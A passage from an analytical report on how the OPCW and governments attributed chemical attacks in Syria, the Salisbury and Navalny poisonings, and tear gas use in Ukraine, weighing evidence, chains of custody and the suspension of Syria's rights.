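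Marea is the exception in the last column. The OPCW (2024) found reasonable grounds to believe that ISIL units had used sulfur mustard during an assault on the town. The IIT eliminated other possible users and established that the shells came from artillery in territory that ISIL controlled, according to iNFOnews' *International watchdog investigation finds Islamic State used mustard gas in 2015 attack*. Chemistry World adds that they were ordinary 122-millimetre artillery shells modified to carry a liquid. The IIT also identified four individual perpetrators but withheld their names, as L'Orient Today's *Watchdog says IS used mustard agent in 2015 shelling* reported.

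The Marea finding shows that the IIT can name a non-state actor, not only the Syrian government. But it was an easy test of impartiality, because ISIL had no seat at the OPCW and no government to defend it, and almost everyone fighting in Syria was its enemy. A finding against a rebel group with Western or Gulf backing would be much stronger evidence of the IIT's independence. The IIT has made no such finding, possibly because no such group carried out any of the attacks it has examined.

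### Which attacks the IIT chooses

Seven attacks are a small part of the war, and the IIT decides which eligible cases to take. It considers how severe the attack was, how much reliable information there is, and which chemical was involved. Kafr Zeita was not on the first list of cases because the FFM had not finished its report. One could object that this freedom lets the IIT pick the attacks that suit its conclusions.

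The IIT replies that it published its criteria at the outset and applied the same ones when it added Kafr Zeita. Choosing cases with good evidence is sensible for a small team, and it doesn't make the findings wrong. But the table attributes six of seven selected attacks to the Syrian air force, which, as with the FFM's totals, does not show what share of all chemical attacks the air force carried out.

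The IIT considered "patterns of similar incidents" when choosing Kafr Zeita, and this criterion deserves more suspicion than the others. The IIT later noted that its finding was consistent with a pattern of helicopter attacks with chlorine cylinders. If a team selects cases partly because they resemble earlier ones, the resemblance is no longer independent support. But the team also had damage, chemical evidence and witnesses specific to Kafr Zeita. The finding should rest on that evidence, and for the most part it does.

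### Where the information comes from

The IIT cannot seize evidence, so it relies on governments and private groups to volunteer it, and many of them had taken sides in the war. SNHR (2024), a Syrian human rights group, describes itself as a principal source for all the reports the IIT had published by then, and in the same statement it supports the team's "crucial mandate". Intelligence agencies hostile to the Syrian government may have helped at least as much.

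To guard against unreliable evidence, the IIT checks the metadata and location of photographs and videos, looks for separate sources that support each other, and refuses to pay anyone for help. Organisations that introduce witnesses must make sure that nobody has pressured those witnesses. The IIT also invited Syria and other states to provide evidence for the staging theory, but none did. If the Syrian government had radar data showing that no aircraft were flying, handing it over would have been the easiest way to embarrass the investigators.

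These safeguards are much better at detecting false evidence than at detecting what a source has withheld. A state could give the IIT genuine intercepts that incriminate an enemy and withhold others that complicate the story, and corroboration would not reveal the omission. The laboratories and ballistics experts worked largely from a cylinder in the OPCW's possession, so a partisan source could have done little to affect their results. Selective disclosure is a greater risk for the findings on who controlled the helicopters and who could authorise the use of chlorine, because they depend far more on information whose origin the public cannot see.

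Endorsements by governments are unlikely to reassure anyone who distrusts the IIT's sources. After the fifth report, for example, the European Union declared its "full confidence" in the team's objectivity, impartiality and independence, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*, but the EU had already imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to the Assad government.

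### Two teams under one roof

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) and its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) answer to the same Director-General. If the IIT found that an attack confirmed by the FFM had never happened, it would embarrass both the FFM and the OPCW. Such a finding would probably be especially unwelcome after the bitter argument over Douma.

However, the IIT does its own investigating as well as using the FFM's work. At Kafr Zeita it sampled the cylinder again, used outside experts who were new to the case, and investigated whether the attack had been staged. Its staff came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups of member states. Being in the same organisation as the FFM also helped the IIT, which could examine a cylinder that had been in OPCW custody since 2017 and use the FFM's laboratory data and interviews without negotiating for them with another institution.

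Still, the IIT has upheld the FFM's finding of use in all seven cases. It picks cases with strong evidence, so an honest second team would probably have roughly this record, but so would a team that was reluctant to contradict its colleagues. Independent experts only partly solve the problem because the IIT chooses them and decides what to ask them. A reviewer from outside the OPCW, with access to the classified material and no stake in the first finding, would be a better check.

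## Naming the perpetrator when only states may do it

Outside Syria, no OPCW team has a standing power to identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack. Governments themselves named Russia as responsible for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, his death in prison in 2024, and tear gas attacks in Ukraine. In most of these cases, the OPCW did only the chemical analysis.

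### What a state gets when it asks for help

The OPCW did this work through technical assistance visits, in which it sends a team at a member state's request. The legal basis is a clause in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the Secretariat must provide members with "technical assistance and technical evaluation", including evaluation of chemicals not on the treaty's lists. The Director-General decides whether to send a team and sets its mandate. The team collects samples or receives them from the state, designated laboratories analyse them, and the OPCW reports to the government that requested the visit.

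That government keeps a good deal of control. It can limit what the team sees, and it chooses who else may read the report.

| Case | What the OPCW tested | Who received the full report | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, 2018 | Blood from three patients, samples from contaminated sites, portions of British samples | All member states, as a classified document | A summary without the chemical's name |
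| Amesbury, 2018 | Blood from the survivor, tissue from the woman who died, the contents of a small bottle, portions of British samples | All member states, as a classified document | A summary without the chemical's name |
| Navalny, 2020 | Blood and urine | Germany, which had the OPCW send other members a summary | The same summary, without the biomarkers |
| Ukraine, 2024 and 2025 | Grenades, soil, plants and the remains of a drone, all collected by Ukraine | Everyone | The full report |

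The gaps in the summaries are understandable, since nobody wants to publish the structure of a nerve agent, but they make the results hard to check. In its public summary on Salisbury, the OPCW agreed with Britain about the chemical but did not name it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OPCW confirming that Novichok was the chemical used*, a collection of comments from British scientists, supplied the name. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. The inference was correct, but the public got the name from Britain, which had already announced that it had found a Novichok, and not from the OPCW.

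A government whose samples tested negative could also presumably leave the report classified. Every report in the table supported the requesting state's claim about the chemical. That would be expected if the states were telling the truth, but also if governments published only the results they liked.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The poison also put a police officer, Nick Bailey, in hospital. Scientists at Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory, identified it as a Novichok, and Britain asked the OPCW to check their work.

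The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) records that its team checked the identity documents of all three patients before taking their blood, sampled likely contamination hot spots in the city, and obtained portions of the samples that British officials had collected. The United Kingdom later told the Executive Council that two laboratories had tested the environmental samples, two others had tested the blood, and all four had found the agent.

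Testing the OPCW's samples alongside Britain's was a check on Britain. If British officials had doctored theirs, the OPCW's should have given a different result. Someone could still have contaminated the sites before the team arrived, more than two weeks after the attack. But faking the evidence in the blood of three people whom doctors had been treating throughout that time would have been much harder.

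The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was of "high purity". The OPCW drew no conclusion about who had made or used it.

Britain told the Council that the purity of the Salisbury agent suggested a highly sophisticated laboratory. That seems reasonable, and it makes an amateur poisoner unlikely and a state producer more likely. But chemists rely on impurities when they try to match a sample to a known stock, as they did with Syrian sarin, so the purity also made it harder to show from the chemistry which state had produced the agent.

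On 30 June the same agent poisoned Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley in Amesbury, a few miles from Salisbury, and Sturgess died. Police found a small bottle in Rowley's house. Its contents were 97 to 98% pure nerve agent, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) on that incident. This time the laboratories could identify some of the impurities, but they still could not tell whether the agent came from the same production batch as the one used on the Skripals, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture. A common batch is still very plausible, since otherwise two separate supplies of an extremely rare poison would have turned up in the same part of England within four months. The OPCW did not make this argument from coincidence itself and left it to others.

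### From the chemical to Russia

Britain had accused Russia before the OPCW took any samples. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. She relied on Porton Down's identification of the agent, Russia's past production of it and continuing ability to make it, Russia's record of assassinations, and the assessment that Russia regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. Of these, a chemist could check only the identification. May left open the possibility that Russia had lost control of its nerve agent, and gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain. When no explanation came, she concluded that the Russian state was to blame and expelled 23 diplomats.

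Britain had therefore held a state responsible without naming any of the people who had carried out the attack, which reverses the usual order. It reached this conclusion by elimination. Few states could make a Novichok, fewer had a reason to kill Skripal, and of those only Russia had a record of such killings. Such arguments can be good if the list of candidates is right. Britain's only ground for ruling out theft of the agent from a Russian laboratory was that Russia had been invited to report a theft and had not done so.

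The foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, then overstated Porton Down's findings. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked how Britain could know that the agent came from Russia, he replied that the people at Porton Down had been "absolutely categorical". On 3 April the laboratory's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, told Sky News that his scientists had identified a military-grade Novichok but not its precise source. He said that making it probably required the resources of a state, and that the government had combined the laboratory's results with other information. The Foreign Office deleted a tweet saying that Porton Down's analysis showed the agent was produced in Russia.

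Aitkenhead had contradicted only a shortened version of the case May made in Parliament, since she had never claimed that a laboratory test led to Russia. But many people had heard the shortened version, and Russia exploited the difference. President Vladimir Putin said that about 20 countries could make such agents. Russia called a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council for 4 April and proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which would have given the main suspect a part in the inquiry. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against it and 17 abstained. The abstainers may have doubted the British case, or may just have wanted to stay out of the quarrel.

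When the OPCW published its results on 12 April, Johnson said that Britain had "never doubted the analysis of our scientists at Porton Down", as The Press and Journal reported. This missed the point, because Aitkenhead had not questioned the analysis in his interview. Britain was more careful in its statement to the Council on 18 April, published as *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. Its representative acknowledged that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory the agent came from, and then set out the rest of the British case separately.

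Some of that case came from intelligence. In a letter to NATO on 13 April, Britain's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, wrote that Russia had made and stockpiled small amounts of Novichoks within the past decade. He also wrote that Russia had investigated ways of delivering nerve agents, including applying them to door handles, and that Russian military intelligence had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts since at least 2013. Investigators in Salisbury had found the highest concentration of the agent on the handle of Skripal's front door. Sedwill's claims were far more specific than the claim that Russia could make the poison, but the public had to take his word for them because he did not say how Britain knew.

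The evidence about the suspects was easier to examine. In September 2018 prosecutors charged two men who had travelled from Moscow on Russian passports in the names of Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Security cameras had recorded them in Salisbury on two successive days, the second time near Skripal's house shortly before the attack, and they flew back to Moscow that night. Police had found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. The men told Russian television they were tourists who had come to see the cathedral. May said they were officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, and private investigators soon published what they said were the men's real names. If the two men were GRU officers, this evidence, unlike the chemistry, made it unnecessary to suppose that the nerve agent had been stolen from a Russian laboratory.

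Britain never got to try the suspects. Instead, Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, led a public inquiry into Sturgess's death. In his December 2025 report, he concluded that a team of GRU officers had attacked Skripal and that Putin must have authorised it. The OPCW's investigators in Syria never traced an order that far. Hughes could go further partly because he heard secret intelligence in closed sessions, which no foreign government or journalist could attend. He was independent of ministers, but most of his evidence came from the British police and intelligence services, and Russia took no part.

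### A patient in Berlin

Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in the Russian city of Omsk said they found no poison, and two days later his family had him flown to Berlin. On 24 August, as the Russian Foreign Ministry notes in its chronology, doctors at the Charité hospital reported clinical evidence of poisoning with a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the body needs to switch off nerve signals. These inhibitors include nerve agents but also some pesticides and medicines, so the doctors had not yet shown that anyone had used a chemical weapon. A German military laboratory then identified a Novichok-type agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same result.

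Germany asked for a technical assistance visit on 4 September, in a letter that the OPCW (2021) published only the following August. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), the German authorities told the team that its mission was restricted to taking samples from Navalny and gave it no other information. The team checked his identity and watched hospital staff draw his blood and urine on 6 September. The samples stayed in the OPCW's own laboratory until 11 September, when Germany asked for designated laboratories to analyse them.

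They found that Navalny had been exposed to a cholinesterase inhibitor. The traces it left in his body, known as biomarkers, resembled those of two groups of Novichoks that OPCW members had recently added to the treaty's lists, known as schedules, but the agent itself was not listed.

Whoever poisoned Navalny with an unlisted Novichok variant still used a chemical weapon. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Listing on the most restrictive schedule adds duties to declare and destroy the chemical.

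The OPCW team saw only a patient in a Berlin hospital, so it could not say where, when or how the poison had reached him. Because he fell ill in Russia, most people concluded that he was poisoned there. This is sensible, but it rests on the timing of his symptoms rather than on anything the OPCW tested.

France and Germany said on 7 October, the day after the OPCW's summary, that they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian involvement and responsibility. They were again arguing by elimination, and they did not name a poisoner. The following week, the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a chemical research institute. In December, the investigative groups Bellingcat and The Insider used telephone and travel records to identify officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed Navalny on his trips for years. In March 2021,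 the United States said its intelligence agencies had high confidence that the FSB was responsible. As in Salisbury, governments accused the state before individual suspects were named.

In October 2020, according to the OPCW, Russia also asked the Secretariat to consider sending experts to Russia, but they never went. In letters that the OPCW (2020) later released, the Secretariat explained that its staff first needed an agreement on their legal privileges and immunities, and that Russia had not answered its message of 16 November about this. The Secretariat also insisted that access to Navalny's medical information and samples required his consent. Russia could fairly complain that it was being accused on the basis of samples it had not examined, but Navalny had obvious reasons not to give his blood to the government he accused of poisoning him.

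### Questions with a ten-day deadline

Under Article IX of the Convention, a member can ask another to clarify anything that raises doubts about its compliance. The other state must reply within ten days with enough information to settle the matter. If it does not, the member that asked can take the matter to the Executive Council. It can also demand a challenge inspection, though no state is known to have done so. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

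Britain did not use this procedure in March 2018, when it gave Russia little more than a day to explain itself. Russia replied that it would answer a proper request under the Convention within the ten days allowed. The extra time probably would not have produced a confession, and Britain was free to accuse Russia without asking it anything. But the short deadline gave Russia a procedural complaint that Britain could easily have avoided.

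In October 2021, 45 states, including Britain, used Article IX to send Russia formal questions about the Navalny poisoning and what it had done to investigate. Russia replied in two days, well before the deadline, but largely by asking its own questions of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. It continued to deny that any crime had been proven. The 45 states said they still had no substantive answer.

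A government can therefore meet the deadline without giving any useful information. One advantage of the procedure over technical assistance is that any member can start it. Russia was very unlikely to request an OPCW investigation of its own security service, but it could not stop 45 other governments from asking about it.

### The frog toxin

Navalny died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs.

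In the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), as published by the German Federal Foreign Office, the five governments expressed different degrees of confidence in their claims. They said that analyses of samples from Navalny had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine. Given its toxicity and the reported symptoms, they called poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death. They argued that because Navalny died in Russian custody, Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. But they told the OPCW's Director-General of a "Russian breach" of the Convention without qualification. There was a breach only if Navalny was poisoned and Russia was responsible, so the claim of a breach cannot be more certain than the claim that he was poisoned.

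The argument from custody is nevertheless a good one. In Salisbury, Britain had to explain how Russian agents got close to their victim, but a prison controls who can approach an inmate and what he eats. If someone did poison Navalny, it is hard to see how they could have done it without help from Russian officials.

The chemistry is harder for outsiders to assess because the five governments published no concentrations, methods or custody records. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says that "national laboratories" did the analyses, a phrase missing from the German version. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), citing The Insider, describes them as independent laboratories in five countries and reports that the samples were smuggled out of Russia. The laboratories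 may well have worked independently of one another, but they were working for the five accusing governments, and a sceptic would care most about independence from the accusers.

Russia sent the OPCW a note rejecting the accusation. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports Russia's argument that the OPCW cannot consider the case because epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russian officials said that toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. This argument is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and its schedules include two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. A toxin can come under both treaties, and the five governments cited both.

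Russia's other objection deserves more attention. At the Executive Council in March 2026, its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, asked how Western laboratories had obtained the samples. He suggested that someone had added synthetic epibatidine to them during the two years since Navalny's death, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. He offered no evidence for this, but custody records are meant to rule out such tampering, and smuggled samples are unlikely to have complete records.

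With many poisons, a laboratory could respond by looking for breakdown products that only a living body makes. That may not work here, because laboratory studies cited by The Insider suggest that the human body barely breaks down epibatidine. Comparing the amounts in different tissues might help, if the samples allow it. The Insider also reports that in 2013 scientists at GosNIIOKhT, a Russian institute that investigators have linked to the Novichok programme, published a method for making epibatidine. This shows that Russia could have made the toxin, but anyone able to follow the published method could have made it too.

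The OPCW does not appear to have tested the samples. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, still called the poisoning "highly likely" and cited no OPCW result. At the same meeting, Britain supported a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins for the OPCW. The lack of such a network may be one reason the five governments relied on their own laboratories. An OPCW test could now confirm that the samples contain epibatidine, but it could not show what happened to them before the OPCW received them.

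### Grenades in Ukrainian trenches

In Ukraine, states also made accusations before the OPCW had laboratory results. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, as well as riot control agents. The State Department, quoted in the Kyiv Independent, said this was not an isolated incident and that Russia probably wanted to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. A few days later the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". It did not make its first visit until July, once it had an agreement on the privileges of its staff, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*.

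The first laboratory results concerned an object that fell into a trench near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. According to the material Ukraine gave the OPCW (2024), five Ukrainian border guards told their country's investigators that they heard a drone and, a few minutes later, something hitting the ground. The soldier who went to look reported a pungent smell and said his eyes watered for about five minutes. Almost two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected a silver-coloured grenade, soil from a dark splatter beside it, and a control sample from about ten metres away. Two designated laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and in the soil next to it. One also found a very small amount in the control sample, which might mean only that the gas had drifted.

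Police may use CS on rioters, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The laboratory result therefore came close to establishing a violation, provided somebody had dropped the grenade on the soldiers rather than simply left it there.

The OPCW did not collect these samples itself. It compared Ukraine's paperwork with the metadata of videos and photographs, looked at messages on witnesses' phones, interviewed four people without Ukrainian officials in the room, and concluded that the chain of custody was intact. Such checks are very likely to expose a clumsy forgery but are less effective against a coordinated one, because the same government supplied the grenade, most of the records and the witnesses.

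In February 2025 another OPCW report (2025) reported CS in grenades, soil and vegetation from three incidents the previous October. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), published in June, concerned a drone that Ukrainian guards shot down near Mariivka on 28 February. One guard told the OPCW's team that he had intercepted the drone's video signal and watched on his screen as it approached, and that he had recognised the power lines that cross the Dnieper towards the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, on the Russian-held bank. The soldiers found two grenades with the burned drone. The laboratories detected CS in the grenades and, at very low levels, on the drone's frame.

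Mariivka is the most revealing of the OPCW's Ukrainian cases because the guard's account connects the grenades to a drone in flight, whereas the witnesses at Illinka had only heard one. Even so, the OPCW called the other army the "opposing troops" and did not attribute the drone to anyone.

Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported the OPCW's warning that the Illinka investigation had not tried to identify the source of the chemical. After the February report, the Secretariat told Arms Control Today that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (*OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). The Illinka grenade had Cyrillic markings, but Ukrainians use Cyrillic too. A grenade from the October incidents had identical markings, including the digits. This suggests a common supplier, but the OPCW did not pursue that lead.

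Chemistry World ran the headline *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*, although the OPCW had not named Russia as responsible. Britain, like the United States, accused Russia of using chloropicrin, which is more dangerous than CS, and noted that Russian forces had openly admitted using chemical weapons. The three OPCW reports confirmed only CS, in five incidents that Ukraine had selected. By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 chemical attacks.

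Russia objected that the OPCW had exceeded its powers. Its mission argued in June 2025, according to TASS, that technical assistance covers only the assessment of chemicals, not interviews or investigations. The objection has some merit, because the Secretariat had recorded who heard what and when, which goes well beyond chemical analysis. But a laboratory result is of little use if nobody can say where the sample came from, so evaluating it has to include some questioning of witnesses. Russia apparently accepted this a month later. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that in July Russia asked the OPCW for a technical mission to help investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. Izvestia wrote in November 2026 that Moscow expected the experts to arrive in 2027.

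### Ukraine names Russia

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine sent all OPCW members the results of its own investigation into the Illinka grenade. The investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped it from a drone. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, describes their key exhibit, a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the grenade falling. They also traced the supply of such grenades from a Russian state-owned factory to a military arsenal and then to front-line units, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

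The supply chain alone would not show who used the grenade, because armies capture each other's weapons. If the video really shows the attack at Illinka, it is strong evidence of who used it, since the people who posted the video had no reason to help Ukraine.

The OPCW did more in this investigation than in its earlier visits, but it still did not identify who was responsible. Ukraine (2026) had told the Executive Council in March that the Secretariat was supporting its national investigation under the Conference's decisions, which since 2018 have allowed the OPCW to help states on request. The Secretariat also confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain moved quickly from this endorsement to the conclusion that Russia was violating the Convention.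 Good procedures make a conclusion more credible, but the Secretariat's confirmation that Ukraine handled its evidence properly did not mean that it agreed about who dropped the grenade.

Britain seems to have recognised this, because in the same speech it called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union asked for the same thing, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Ukraine wanted a mechanism that would also cover those who organised the grenades' production and supply. The OPCW's members had not set one up by then.

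### Who could check the evidence, and who believed it

| Case | Who held the main evidence | What outsiders could check | Public support for the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury and Amesbury | Britain | The OPCW checked the chemistry with its own samples. Only a British judge heard the secret intelligence in the inquiry. | More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats |
| Navalny, 2020 | Germany, and Russia where he fell ill | The OPCW tested blood and urine that its team had watched hospital staff collect | 45 states put formal questions to Russia |
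| Navalny, 2024 | Five European governments, and Russia at the prison | No known outside test | The five governments made the accusation jointly |
| Ukraine | Ukraine | The OPCW tested samples that Ukraine had collected, and reviewed its procedures | 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop |

In every case the accusers held most of the evidence that incriminated Russia, while Russia controlled any records that might have settled the matter. The OPCW's checks were strongest in Salisbury, where it took its own samples and compared them with Britain's, and weaker in Ukraine, where it relied on evidence that one side in the war had collected.

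Support for the accusations does not follow this ranking closely. Most of the countries that expelled Russian diplomats over Salisbury did so in late March 2018, more than two weeks before the OPCW published its results. They relied on what Britain told them publicly and privately, and many were its allies. The OPCW's findings may have mattered more to governments that had not taken sides, but there is little public evidence that they changed anyone's mind. No OPCW test supported the accusation about epibatidine, yet it met little resistance among Western governments. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, did not dispute it, according to Meduza, although the United States had not signed the statement.

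Elections to the OPCW's Executive Council give a rough idea of opinion across the whole membership. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat on OPCW* reported that on 24 November 2026 Russia lost its fourth consecutive attempt to win a seat, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Some of those governments were no doubt voting against the invasion of Ukraine and not on the evidence about tear gas. The following day, only 34 countries signed the statement calling on Russia to stop using tear gas. Many governments were evidently willing to keep Russia off the Council but not to sign the statement, perhaps because they could vote against Russia without accusing it of anything.

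## Acting on the two findings

Before the OPCW can suspend a state's rights, its Executive Council has to ask that state to correct its conduct. The Council cannot determine which state to ask from a finding that somebody used chlorine.

In February 2015 the Council responded to the FFM's first reports of chlorine attacks in Syria by calling the use of chemical weapons "by anyone under any circumstances" reprehensible, but it did not say who had used them (OPCW, 2015). The FFM's findings mainly led to another investigation. Six months later, the Security Council created the JIM to find out who was responsible.

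After the JIM blamed Syrian forces for three attacks, the Council could direct its measures at Syria. In November 2016 it put Syria's chemical weapons programme on the agenda of all its future regular sessions and ordered inspections twice a year at two Syrian research sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, but Syria kept all its rights as a member.

### From Ltamenah to a suspension

Syria lost some of those rights in April 2021, four years after the three attacks on Ltamenah. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), describes most of the steps that led to it.

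| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 30 March 2017 | Three attacks on Ltamenah | |
| 2 November 2017 | First FFM report on Ltamenah | 7 months |
| 13 June 2018 | Second FFM report on Ltamenah | 7 months |
| 27 June 2018 | The Conference gives the OPCW the power to identify perpetrators | 2 weeks |
| June 2019 | The IIT starts work | 12 months |
| 8 April 2020 | The IIT names the Syrian air force | 9 months |
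| 9 July 2020 | The Council gives Syria 90 days to meet its demands | 3 months |
| 14 October 2020 | The Director-General reports that Syria has met none of them | 3 months |
| 21 April 2021 | The Conference suspends Syria's rights | 6 months |

The IIT may not decide whether a state has broken the treaty, so governments had to do that. In July 2020, France's ambassador told the Council that the draft decision condemned "the non-compliance of the Syrian regime", according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The decision passed by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions, according to The Trench. That was one more than the 28 votes the Council needs for such a decision, however many members abstain. If two supporters had abstained, the IIT's first report would have led to no request to Syria, and so no basis for a penalty.

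The Council demanded that Syria declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still possessed, and resolve the gaps in the stockpile declaration it had submitted after joining the treaty. None of these demands required Syria to admit the attacks or hand over a suspect. Legally, Syria's rights were suspended because it had not met these demands. AP (2026) later described the suspension as a punishment for the repeated use of toxic gas, which fairly describes the politics.

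The Conference argued, as it had in 2018, that Syria's use of these weapons showed it had not declared and destroyed them all. This is a good argument for sarin, because Syria was supposed to have given up its whole stockpile by 2014. If its air force dropped sarin in 2017, Syria had either kept some or made more. Masterson reports that an impurity linked the Ltamenah sarin to Syria's own stock, so the argument might have worked even without a named user. If rebels had stolen the sarin, the government would still have had to explain when it lost the ingredients and why it had not told the OPCW. Still, naming the air force seems to have persuaded governments to act on a problem they already knew about. The OPCW had been unable to confirm Syria's declaration since 2014, but the Council set its deadline only after the IIT had identified the air force as responsible.

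The Conference's wording also became more confident in the course of its decision. Paragraph 2 condemns the use of chemical weapons "as reported by the IIT" and repeats that the team had reasonable grounds to believe Syria was responsible. Paragraph 4 treats Syria's use of the weapons as an established fact and as proof of something else. Member states may reach a firmer conclusion than their investigators, but they did not say what standard they had applied.

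The suspension passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It won five more votes than the 2018 decision to let the OPCW identify perpetrators, and nine fewer members opposed it. Some governments that disliked the new power may have found it harder to vote against its first result, though the two votes were on different questions. Another 57 members did not vote. FDD (2021), an American think tank, criticised this and the nine months the OPCW had taken since the Council set a deadline. The Russian Federation (2022) called the suspension "truly a black day" in the organisation's history.

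Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in the OPCW. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) called the move "largely symbolic". Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The OPCW could not have expelled Syria because, as Syria Direct explained, its rules do not let it deprive a state of membership. The rule is sensible, since an expelled state would no longer owe the OPCW declarations or inspections.

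Assad's government never met the three demands. The suspension came too late to prevent most of the harm. Jeles reports that Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, dates the last attack in the series to 2019. In November 2023 the Conference took further measures, including work with member states to stop transfers of chemicals and delivery equipment that might be used for weapons. The OPCW (2023) also sent that decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly and urged them to act.

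### Missiles before findings

On 4 April 2017, five days after the last of the three Ltamenah attacks, sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase three days later, saying the attack had come from there. Within a week of the Douma attack the following year, American, British and French forces bombed Syrian government sites.

| Attack | Military response | FFM's finding of use | Finding on who was responsible |
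|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | None | 7 to 15 months later | 3 years later, by the IIT |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 3 days later | Nearly 3 months later | Nearly 7 months later, by the JIM |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 7 days later | Nearly 11 months later | 4 years and 9 months later, by the IIT |

No international team could have reported in three or seven days, whatever its mandate. So a single body with the power to answer both questions would not have given these governments a finding in time unless they had been willing to wait months.

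At the end of June 2017, the FFM confirmed that sarin or a similar substance had been used at Khan Shaykhun, though it had been unable to visit the town. TRT World quoted Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, as looking forward to an independent investigation "to confirm exactly who was responsible". Twelve weeks earlier, her government had bombed the airbase it held responsible.

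The later findings could show whether the governments that carried out the strikes had accused the right party. For Khan Shaykhun, they support the American accusation. The JIM blamed the Syrian government that October, and the IIT later traced the Ltamenah sarin flights to Shayrat. The IIT's finding makes the choice of target look much better justified than it did to outsiders at the time, though it does not prove that the Khan Shaykhun flight also started there.

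The record on Douma is more mixed. The IIT eventually agreed with the three governments that the Syrian air force was responsible, but laboratories found no trace of the nerve agent that the White House had suggested was used. If the FFM had found that there was no chemical attack, the three governments would have bombed Syria for something that never happened, and Syria could at best have hoped for an apology or compensation.

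Correctly identifying who dropped the cylinders also does not settle whether the strikes were lawful. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the Council had not authorised these strikes. Britain argued in 2018 that international law also permits force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering, but many governments and lawyers dispute this.

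Striking before investigators report can also make their findings harder to trust. After three permanent members of the Security Council bombed Syria over Douma, a finding that nobody had used a chemical weapon there would have humiliated them. Anyone who disliked the FFM's report could then claim that those governments had pressured the inspectors, which is hard to disprove even if false.

### Getting the evidence to a court

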